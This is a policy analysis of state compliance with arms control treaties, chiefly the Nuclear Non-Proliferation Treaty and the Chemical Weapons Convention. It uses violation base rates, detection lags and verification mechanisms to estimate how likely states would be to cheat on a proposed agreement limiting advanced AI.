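# How often states break arms control and technology agreements, and what that implies for an AI agreement

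## What a compliance rate measures, and why it matters for an AI agreement

Arms control agreements are promises between states not to build, keep, test or sell certain weapons and the technology behind them. The best known cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Others have limited missiles, warships and exports of sensitive equipment. Most states that signed these agreements have kept them, and a few have secretly broken them.

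Some researchers and officials now propose a similar agreement to limit the most advanced AI systems, which they fear could cause a catastrophe. Such an agreement would reduce that risk most if every party kept it, and less as the chance of cheating grows. No AI agreement of this kind has a track record, so an estimate of that chance has to start from older agreements on other technologies.

Estimating whether states will keep an AI agreement is much like deciding whether to let a flat to a stranger. Suppose 2 of a building's last 40 tenants stopped paying rent. The base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, is 5 percent, and the 40 tenants are the reference class. If the landlord starts from 5 percent and adjusts it after reading the applicant's bank statements, 5 percent is the prior, meaning the probability one starts from before weighing evidence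 about the particular case. Now suppose the applicant is self-employed, and so were 8 of the 40 tenants, including both who defaulted. If the landlord counts only the self-employed tenants, the same history gives a base rate of 25 percent. Treaty compliance rates also depend on which cases are counted, and that choice can make them misleading, whether by mistake or on purpose.

### Defection, technical breach and exit

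*Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a study by international experts for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, starts from the widest meaning of non-compliance, which is any failure to meet a treaty obligation. It adds that not all violations deserve equal treatment. A compliance rate that counted a late report the same as a secret weapons program would be no use for assessing an AI agreement.

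A party defects from an agreement when it does something the agreement forbids while still bound by it, and the breach matters to the agreement's purpose. North Korea defected from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five of the member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It was already violating the treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

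A technical breach is a late report, a missed deadline or a similar failure that does not defeat the agreement's purpose. For example, in 2024 Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia had still not brought into force the inspection agreements that the NPT requires, but the department lists none of the three as a suspect.

Exit is lawful withdrawal, suspension or expiry. Russia withdrew in November 2023 from the treaty that capped conventional forces in Europe.

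*Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth 2019) draws a related distinction between a treaty's primary obligations, such as never using chemical weapons, and its secondary ones, such as submitting information on time. Not every secondary failure is merely technical. Under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among European, Central Asian and North American states to tell each other about their armed forces, Uzbekistan has not supplied its annual data since 2003. In 2022, Belarus failed to give proper notice of the Russian troops gathering on its territory to attack Ukraine. Both are reporting failures, but Belarus's was more serious because it concerned exactly the kind of event the notices were created to disclose.

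It can also be hard to tell exit from defection. New START capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026. Russia declared the treaty suspended in February 2023. American officials called the suspension "purported" and still treated Russia as bound, so the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records continuing violations during what Russia would consider a lawful pause. The United States meanwhile withheld its own data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, calling these steps lawful countermeasures. Dunworth notes that the law on countermeasures under arms control treaties is not entirely clear, although her doubts mainly concern bans on using a weapon.

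Withdrawals should be counted separately from secret defections. When a state withdraws, the others know and can respond, but if it defects in secret, they keep restraining themselves after their rival has stopped. An AI agreement could fail either way, so a low defection rate would offer little reassurance if the main parties withdrew.

### Three denominators

Suppose a treaty banning some weapon has 100 parties. Ten of them are capable parties, meaning they have the means to do what the treaty forbids and some evident reason to want to. If three of those ten cheat, the defection rate is 3 percent of all parties, or 30 percent of capable parties.

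The remaining measure is the party-year, which is one state bound by one agreement for one year. If the invented treaty has run for 20 years, it has accumulated 2,000 party-years, 200 of them from capable parties. In this example, each case of cheating lasted five years.

| Measure | Defections | Out of | Defection rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 3 | 100 | 3% | 97% |
| Capable parties | 3 | 10 | 30% | 70% |
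| Party-years | 15 | 2,000 | 0.75% | 99.25% |
| Party-years of capable parties | 15 | 200 | 7.5% | 92.5% |

A defender of the treaty can quote 99.25 percent compliance and a critic 70 percent, using the same facts. The higher figure is less informative because it mostly counts years in which countries without a weapons programme did not start one.

Dunworth writes that the vast majority of states pose no security risk to the treaties on weapons of mass destruction and have never held stockpiles of these weapons. Many joined the NPT for reasons that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, such as access to trade and technical help, or a wish to look like responsible members of the international community. They do comply, but we can learn little from their compliance about what a state does when it is tempted to break a treaty. The same caution applies to some treaties with apparently spotless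 records. GCSP counts it as a success that agreements have kept weapons of mass destruction out of outer space, Antarctica and the deep seabed. It is a success, but how much it shows about compliance depends on how many parties ever had a strong reason to put weapons there.

Very few states can train the most advanced AI systems, and theirs are the signatures that would matter in an AI agreement. The compliance rate among parties capable of the restricted activity is therefore more relevant than the rate among all parties.

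The rate among capable parties is also easier to get wrong, because someone has to list those parties, usually after the event. An analyst may well overlook states that could have cheated but did not, because they lack the proof of capability that cheating provides. If the list for the invented treaty missed five such states, the true rate is 3 in 15, or 20 percent. The fair procedure is to set the test for capability before looking for cheats.

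Counting party-years adjusts for the different ages of agreements. Defections have had ten times as long to occur under a treaty that has run for 50 years as under one that has run for five. In the invented treaty, three defections began in 200 capable party-years, or 1.5 for every hundred. At that rate, we would expect 0.75 defections from an AI agreement among five capable parties over ten years, which is 50 capable party-years. This estimate makes the strong assumptions that the rate stays constant and that states would be about as tempted by AI as they were by the banned weapon.

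### Who decides that a state has cheated

Each of these rates depends on a count of violations, which requires someone to declare that a state has cheated. No supreme international body has the authority to do this, as Dunworth explains, and states make their own arrangements for it in each treaty they negotiate. Courts rarely play a part. For example, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can take a dispute over its interpretation to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent, and none ever has.

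The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which consists of 35 governments, judges compliance for nuclear materials. The agency's inspectors visit sites, take samples and check each state's accounts of its material. Their findings go to the Board, which decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance and whether to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. In November 2024, for example, the Board censured Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation into possible undeclared nuclear material and asked the agency's director general for a comprehensive report.

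The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divides the work in a similar way. Its technical staff inspect and investigate. Governments then decide whether the findings amount to a violation, through a 41-member Executive Council and a yearly conference of all the parties.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. Russia filed a complaint about the United States in 2022, and American officials dismissed it as disinformation. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, which in effect ended the UN's own monitoring of those sanctions.

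The US State Department's annual compliance report is therefore the nearest thing to a running record across all the treaties. The law requires the report by 15 April each year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Annual Report to Congress*. The department writes it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the military chiefs. The report draws on intelligence, inspections, open sources and diplomatic exchanges, and some of its findings are in classified annexes.

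The April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, has separate grades for binding treaties and political commitments, and within each it distinguishes settled findings from suspicions.

| Grade | Meaning | Example from the April 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The US has determined that a state acted contrary to a binding obligation | North Korea's biological weapons programme |
| Compliance concern | The US has reason to believe that a state may have done so, but facts or law remain uncertain | China's military research on toxins |
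| Non-adherence | A state has not kept a political commitment | Armenia's missing military data under the Vienna Document |
| Adherence concern | A state may not have kept a political commitment | Russia's and China's moratoria on nuclear tests |

A count of violators can double if it includes states that raised only concerns. In 2024 the U.S. State Department found Russia and North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had concerns about two more states, China and Iran. The department's grades can also change between editions of its report. In the 2023 edition, Iran's failure to cooperate with the IAEA's investigation raised "concerns". By the 2025 edition, the department judged the same failure, together with Iran's refusal to supply early design information for new nuclear plants, to be a violation.

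The report's coverage also changes between editions. The 2005 edition named six countries under the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Arms Control Association, which noted at the time that the supposedly annual report had appeared only once before under President George W. Bush. The 2018 edition covered only Russia, and the 2019 edition brought other countries back, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A trend in those numbers would mostly reflect editorial decisions rather than changes in cheating. The layout can also mislead readers, because the main text of the 2025 edition contains no findings on other states' chemical weapons. The department puts those in a separate report. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as the states faulted in that separate report in 2022.

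The State Department's compliance reports also assess the department's own government. They found the United States in compliance with all its obligations in both 2022 and 2024, so a count that relied on them alone would show no American defections in either year, even if there had been some. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* accuses the Trump administration of using the 2020 edition to justify leaving treaties. It points to that edition's accusation that Russia had carried out nuclear experiments with an explosive yield. The department kept its evidence in a classified annex and admitted that it did not know how many, "if any", self-sustaining experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. The 2020 edition also left out the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, from which the United States had withdrawn.

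The charge has merit, but it mainly concerns what the reports emphasize and what evidence they omit. The Federation of American Scientists agreed that Russia had probably been violating the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles for years. The 2020 edition also found Russia in full compliance with New START although the administration was reluctant to extend that treaty, which would be odd if policy simply dictated the findings. Other critics think the department is too soft. *Annual Compliance Report* (Spring and Dodge 2012), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity", and Dodge (2015) accused the department of leaving out known Russian violations.

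Complaints of bias from both directions do not cancel out, because the bias may change with the administration. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (New Paradigms Forum, 2020), Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, reviewed the American findings on Moscow from 1984 to 2020 and saw in them the tension of the late Cold War, the relaxation after it and the return of rivalry. Moscow may cheat more when relations are bad, or Washington may be more willing to say so. We cannot tell which from the findings alone. The sensible way to use the report is to count violations and concerns separately, and to give more weight to findings that the IAEA or the OPCW shares.

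A current dispute shows that a finding of noncompliance can depend heavily on who makes it. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* notes that the State Department had earlier expressed only "concerns" about Chinese testing activities, and The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* adds that the department's April 2025 report did not mention the alleged test. The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 tremor detected by a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away. A State Department official quoted in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. An international monitoring group said it had detected no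 such event, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). China has signed the treaty that bans all nuclear tests, but the treaty has never entered into force, so even a proven test might not strictly count as defection.

If the accusation is right, the detection lag, meaning the time between the start of a defection and its discovery, was more than five years for the public. Some defections take longer to surface, and others presumably never do. Every count of violations includes only detected cheating, so a usable rate needs some allowance for the rest. Libya worked secretly on nuclear weapons while it belonged to the NPT, and according to GCSP, the international system failed to detect its programmes. Libya gave them up in December 2003. A careful analyst relying on public findings in November 2003 would have counted it as compliant.

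## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA's Board of Governors has formally found six states in breach of their nuclear obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is a small number for a treaty that almost every country has joined, but most of those countries never tried to get nuclear weapons, before or after the treaty, and two of the six hid their work for well over a decade.

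### The bargain and the inspections

The NPT took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, but they promise to work toward disarmament and to help other members with peaceful nuclear technology. All other members agree never to seek nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* explains. Argentina, which did not join until 1995, dismissed the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed". India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

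The counts below leave out the five nuclear powers because their promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline and no inspectors, so nobody can say when slow negotiation would have become a breach.

Every other member must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Safeguards are the declarations and inspections the agency uses to check that a state is not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The state declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors check these accounts, and seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. Safeguards are meant to reveal quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis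 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The agency can detect cheating but has no power to stop it. Once the Board has referred a breach to the Security Council, governments decide on any punishment. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, treats this division of labour as basic to the whole system.

Until 1991 the inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declarations were correct, meaning that the declared material was where the state said it was. They did little to check whether the declarations were complete, so they might catch a state diverting declared material but were likely to miss material it had never declared.

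Iraq had hidden nuclear activities alongside those it declared. After these came to light, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided between 1991 and 1993 that the agency had both the right and the duty to look for undeclared material as well as check declared material. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state declares much more of its nuclear industry, including centrifuge factories that hold no nuclear material, and lets inspectors into more places at short notice. States can choose whether to accept it. CSIS counted 133 that had, and warned that the agency still has trouble checking whether the other states' declarations are complete.

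### Six findings of non-compliance

The Board judges only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, not whether it was trying to build a bomb, so the facts behind each finding also need to be examined. In the table, starting dates are approximate, and "years hidden" counts the years from the starting date to the first public or official discovery.

| State | Secret work began | Discovery | Years hidden | Who exposed it | First Board finding |
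|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | about 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War | July 1991 |
| Romania | 1985 | 1992 | 7 | Romania's new government | June 1992 |
| North Korea | about 1989 | 1992 | 3 | IAEA inspectors | April 1993 |
| Libya | early 1980s | 2003 | about 20 | Libya itself | March 2004 |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An opposition group in exile | September 2005 |
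| Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence | June 2011 |

**Iraq.** After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a large secret effort to enrich uranium, while inspectors kept visiting its declared plants and found no discrepancies. The effort might have stayed secret if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The programme already had a complete weapon design, and CSIS cites experts who think Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test. The IAEA then supervised the destruction of Iraq's nuclear facilities during the 1990s. In 2003 the Bush administration insisted that Iraq still had active weapons programmes, but UN inspectors under Hans Blix found no evidence of any. An analyst who relied on American accusations that year would have wrongly counted Iraq as still cheating.

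**Romania.** Under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romanian scientists separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium and did not declare it. The government that replaced him told the agency and invited inspectors in. The Board found non-compliance and informed the Security Council, but no further action was needed. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, about 80,000 times what Romania had separated. Secretly separating plutonium is a step toward a weapon, so this breach was more serious than a late report, but it was far less serious than Iraq's programme.

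North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and North Korea refused to show them two sites that might have settled the question. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The NPT allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if it explains what extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

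North Korea suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. In 2002 American officials accused it of pursuing a second route to the bomb through enriched uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and declared itself out of the treaty in January 2003 on one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the other 89 days of the notice period in 1993. The remaining members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The case therefore counts as both a defection, for what North Korea did as a member, and an exit.

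**Libya** did undeclared uranium work for about two decades, and later bought centrifuges and a weapon design from Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's network. It gave up the whole program in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. The IAEA Board of Governors found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and informed the Security Council. Inspectors then checked the dismantling.

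**Iran.** Iran secretly built up its enrichment programme from 1985, and exiles revealed two of its hidden sites in 2002. Inspectors uncovered much of the rest from 2003. According to the IAEA and Western governments, Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran has always denied this. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and, when it refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions.

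**Syria.** In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir el-Zor in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the site and said the building had nothing to do with nuclear work. Inspectors visited the site once, in 2008, and found uranium particles that Syria could not credibly explain. In 2011 the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but the Security Council took no action.

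The case was still open when Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. In August 2026 the new government led inspectors to Deir el-Zor and to a second, undisclosed site. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, then said that the secret reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. The agency also reported tons of nuclear material at one Syrian site, according to a headline alongside Al-Monitor's *UN watchdog formally ends probe into Assad-era nuclear sites* (2026). On 9 September 2026 the Board ended its 2011 finding by consensus. The evidence of cheating was then at its strongest, but closing the file made diplomatic sense because the new government had cooperated. A list of states currently in breach is therefore no use for counting compliance, since Syria would have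 dropped off it.

Routine inspection exposed only one of the six violations. Of the others, one came to light through a lost war, two because governments changed their minds, one through a group of exiles and one through a foreign intelligence service, although inspectors did a great deal in Iran once they knew where to look. The violations stayed hidden for a median of eight years. A state needs roughly that long to build a bomb from scratch, so discovery often came in time to matter. If violations of an AI agreement stayed hidden for that long, they would probably be discovered far too late.

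The stronger safeguards have a better record, though the evidence is limited. Of the programmes in the table, only Syria's began after 1997, and Syria under Assad never accepted the Additional Protocol. As far as anyone knows, no state has started a weapons programme after bringing the protocol into force. Perhaps the wider access deters cheating, or perhaps states that intend to cheat do not accept it.

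### Iran since June 2025

The Board has found Iran in non-compliance a second time, and published accounts disagree about when it did so.

The dispute began with three old sites where, according to the IAEA's 31 May report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had never credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities. The agency judged that all three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The IAEA Board responded on 12 June with a resolution of the same title (2025), which faulted Iran for not explaining uranium particles and not saying where some nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone. The resolution found that Iran's many failures to cooperate since 2019 amount to "non-compliance with its obligations", as quoted in Murphy's *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation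 Obligations* (2025).

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that when the Board urged Iran in November 2025 to apply safeguards in full, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections there would resume.

The resolution of 10 June 2026 dealt mainly with this newer problem. According to its full title, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) also covers Iran's duties under Security Council resolutions, which had come back into force in 2025. The Board demanded full information about Iran's enriched uranium and access to its sites (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). It did not refer the matter to the Security Council until 9 September, the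 same day it closed Syria's file.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the bombing. But the sentence that Murphy quoted shows that the Board had already made the finding a year earlier, before the bombing and for a different reason. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) also traces the September referral to the 2025 finding, and explains that the Board needed a further resolution to report it. The June 2026 text may well have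 repeated the finding. *New IAEA draft resolution recycles Iran 'non-compliance' myth* (2026), an article from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, complained that the draft did so.

Iran appears once in the totals below because the 2025 finding concerns Iran's failure to account for the same programme that the Board had condemned twenty years before.

It is harder to say whether Iran has done something new since June 2025. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent needed for weapons, and Grossi has said that the stock could yield up to ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but the agency has not checked Iran's since the bombing, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency also does not know exactly where one new enrichment plant near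 Isfahan is. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the war began.

Iran's ambassador to the agency calls safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of further attack, but reaffirmed that it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. Iran has a better excuse than most states in this position have had, but it still has a legal duty to cooperate. A state that wanted to hide uranium would also make the same argument.

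Iran may also leave the treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the presiding board of parliament in September 2026, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided on it, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports. The leaders had not announced a decision, so Iran remained bound. Its departure would be the second in the treaty's history and would count as an exit rather than a breach, though that distinction might matter little to the other members if Iran kept the uranium.

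The Security Council is unlikely to act on the September referral, because Russia and China can veto any measure and both voted against reporting Iran. In 2006 a similar report led to sanctions. If states notice that a finding of noncompliance now brings weaker penalties than it once did, the past rate of cheating will understate the future rate. Kaplow (2014) tested a related idea using data on violations of the non-proliferation rules, and found strong support for the view that a regime's track record affects how well its members comply later. Kaplow (2022) argues in *Compliance* that each member keeps the bargain only so long as the others do. On that view, each violation makes others more likely.

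### Cases without a finding

Some members broke the rules without drawing a formal finding of non-compliance. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea told the agency that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium with lasers in 2000. The Board shared the agency's serious concern but took no further action. It treated Egypt similarly in 2005, after inspectors learned of uranium experiments that Egypt had failed to declare.

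Romania had made no more plutonium than South Korea, so the amounts do not explain why the Board condemned only Romania. The reason may have been political. Romania's new rulers had asked for the inspection and had reason to want Ceaușescu's government condemned, while South Korea was an American ally with a reputation to protect.

Two other cases, Taiwan and Yugoslavia, look more serious. Both joined the NPT in 1970. The United States pressed Taiwan to shut down work that looked like a weapons programme, once in the 1970s and again in 1988. Yugoslavia restarted its weapons programme after India's first nuclear test in 1974 and dropped it in 1987. Neither case is on the Board's list, and most details of Yugoslavia's programme became public only after the country had broken up.

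Scholars disagree about which states have had a nuclear weapons programme. Jo and Gartzke, two political scientists who built a widely used dataset, classify Egypt as never having had one because its ambitions in the 1950s and 1960s did not turn into a programme. There are so few cases that classifying one state differently can change a study's results.

### Counting the cheats

Counting North Korea, 191 states have joined the NPT, 186 of them as non-nuclear states. Five of those 186 (Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), or 2.7 percent, defected in the full sense, by secretly doing work that brought them closer to a weapon. Including Romania raises the share to 3.2 percent.

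A fairer test would look only at states with some interest in the bomb. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) identifies 31 states that have at least explored nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. Of these, 17 launched a weapons programme (16 in another version of Bleek's summary) and ten acquired weapons. Eight of the 31 could never have cheated as non-nuclear members, because five joined the treaty as nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The other 23 all joined at some point.

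| Who counts as a cheat | Number | Share of all non-nuclear parties | Share of the 23 that ever explored weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran, Syria | 5 | 2.7% | 22% |
| The same, plus Romania | 6 | 3.2% | 26% |
| The same, plus Taiwan and Yugoslavia | 8 | 4.3% | 35% |

The list of 23 capable parties is imperfect. Sweden and Switzerland seriously considered nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s but had lost most of their interest by the time the treaty bound them, so including states like them makes the rate look too low. The list also leaves out states that had enemies and could have built a bomb but never took the first step. CSIS notes that dozens of states have the money and skill to build one. If the treaty dissuaded some that were tempted, they are its best successes, and leaving them out makes the rate look too high.

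Counting only states that explored or pursued weapons while the treaty bound them would make nearly every state on the list a cheat by definition, because the NPT forbids its non-nuclear members to pursue weapons. Counting only states that launched a programme at any time has a milder form of the same problem. Removing the same eight states from Bleek's 17 leaves nine, of which five (56 percent) cheated. South Africa is one of the four that did not, because it built its bombs outside the treaty and destroyed them before joining.

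The 22 percent figure is therefore the most useful of these, and 35 percent is a reasonable upper value for known cases. Both figures cover a state's whole time in the treaty, which has been several decades for most of the 23 states.

According to CSIS, no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. Of the five states that broke the treaty, only North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and it withdrew before its first nuclear test. When the other four were discovered, they either lost their programmes or had not yet built a weapon.

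### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

In 1963 President Kennedy said that he could see 15 to 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In 1957 American intelligence listed Sweden, Japan and Canada among the leading candidates to acquire them, none of which built them (Potter 2010, *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*). The treaty may have kept the number down, or the forecasts may have overestimated how many governments wanted nuclear weapons.

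Sceptics prefer the second explanation, that states join the NPT because they have already decided against nuclear weapons, and that the treaty doesn't change what they do. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues that the treaty looks successful mainly because few leaders have wanted what it prohibits. If it had held many states back, he adds, there would have been far more proliferation before it existed. Etel Solingen studied nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that gave up nuclear weapons had decided to do so before they ratified the treaty. She also points out that membership did not stop Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons.

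Potter finds both arguments suggestive but thinks they depend too much on a few states. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar offer broader evidence for the sorting. They analysed when states joined the treaty between 1968 and 2000, and found that those with peaceful surroundings, or with little technical chance of building a bomb, signed relatively quickly, while states with more to give up tended to join late.

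A simple comparison of NPT members and non-members is misleading because some members would not have sought nuclear weapons anyway. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. Some states joined with no interest in the bomb. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to gain nuclear technology, and inspections then hindered them. In a third group, a new government with nuclear ambitions inherited a treaty that its predecessor had signed, and could not leave without revealing those ambitions. All three look identical in the data, and the states with ambitions have every reason to pose as the first kind.

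*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, a 2016 article by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most serious attempt to get around this problem. It covers 1970 to 2000 and treats each country in each year as a separate observation. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the NPT, based on its measurable characteristics. They then matched observations of treaty members with observations of non-members that were very similar on that estimate and on other variables. They ran a regression on the matched sample to compare how often the two groups pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

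They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a member had a 1.14 percent chance. If the treaty caused all of that difference, it cut a member's risk by about five-sixths.

Matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe. Two states may look alike on paper while one of them secretly wants the bomb, and that desire would affect both whether it joins the treaty and what it does afterwards. Fuhrmann and Lupu concede that they cannot measure every relevant factor, but they tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn their result. CSIS reports that it would have to be quite strong.

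The reply is a good defence of the conclusion that the treaty reduced the pursuit of weapons, but a much weaker defence of the size of the reduction, since a moderate hidden factor could shrink the effect considerably without reversing it. Secrecy probably also inflates the estimate. Members have more reason than non-members to hide a weapons programme, so their 1.14 percent probably leaves out more undiscovered cases. One could reasonably conclude from the same evidence that the NPT cut the risk by, say, half.

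The 1.14 percent figure is the estimated chance that a member pursues weapons in a given year, not the chance that it starts to cheat in that year. A programme that runs for a decade may count in all ten years.

Earlier research does not settle whether the NPT reduces proliferation. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 quantitative studies. In six, NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, while in the other seven the results were mixed or showed no significant relationship. There have been so few nuclear programmes that a study could easily miss a real effect, so this split is less damaging to the case for the treaty than it sounds. But the favourable result does depend heavily on method. Jo and Gartzke, for example, concluded that members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and that the nuclear technology the treaty helps to spread offset even this.

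Bleek's own statistical work could reconcile some of these findings. Potter reports that Bleek found no effect of signing the NPT on whether a state starts a weapons programme, but found that members which had started one were less likely to finish it. The cases fit this pattern well. Five states started or continued secret programmes while they were members, and the only one that went on to acquire the bomb left the treaty first.

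## The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and, unlike the NPT, makes no exception for the great powers. Every party must give up its chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which held most of the world's supply. Eight states have declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of everything declared up to then. But Libya and Syria left weapons out of their declarations, and there is strong evidence that Russia kept or rebuilt a secret capability.

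### What the convention bans and how inspectors check it

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. According to Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), many states signed it with reservations that largely reduced it to a promise not to use the weapons first. The 1997 convention bans developing, making, storing and using chemical weapons. Each party must destroy its chemical weapons and eliminate the plants that made them.

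Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses, so the convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating drinking water, but a bomb that releases it over a village is a chemical weapon. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

A new party must declare its weapons, their storage sites and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the OPCW, the organization that runs the convention, compare the declaration with what they find at the sites, then supervise the destruction of the weapons. They also routinely inspect civilian chemical plants that handle substances a weapons programme could use.

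These inspections cover only what a state has declared, which was also the weakness of nuclear safeguards before 1991. To address this, the convention allows challenge inspections, in which any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory at short notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can block the inspection only by a vote of three-quarters of its members, or 31 of the 41.

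No party has requested a challenge inspection in the nearly 30 years since the convention took effect. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's first years but never requested an inspection there. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim to have been cleared. The accuser might also face a challenge in return. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged the parties to set a precedent. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but a government with something to hide could reasonably bet that nobody will request one.

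### The declared stockpiles

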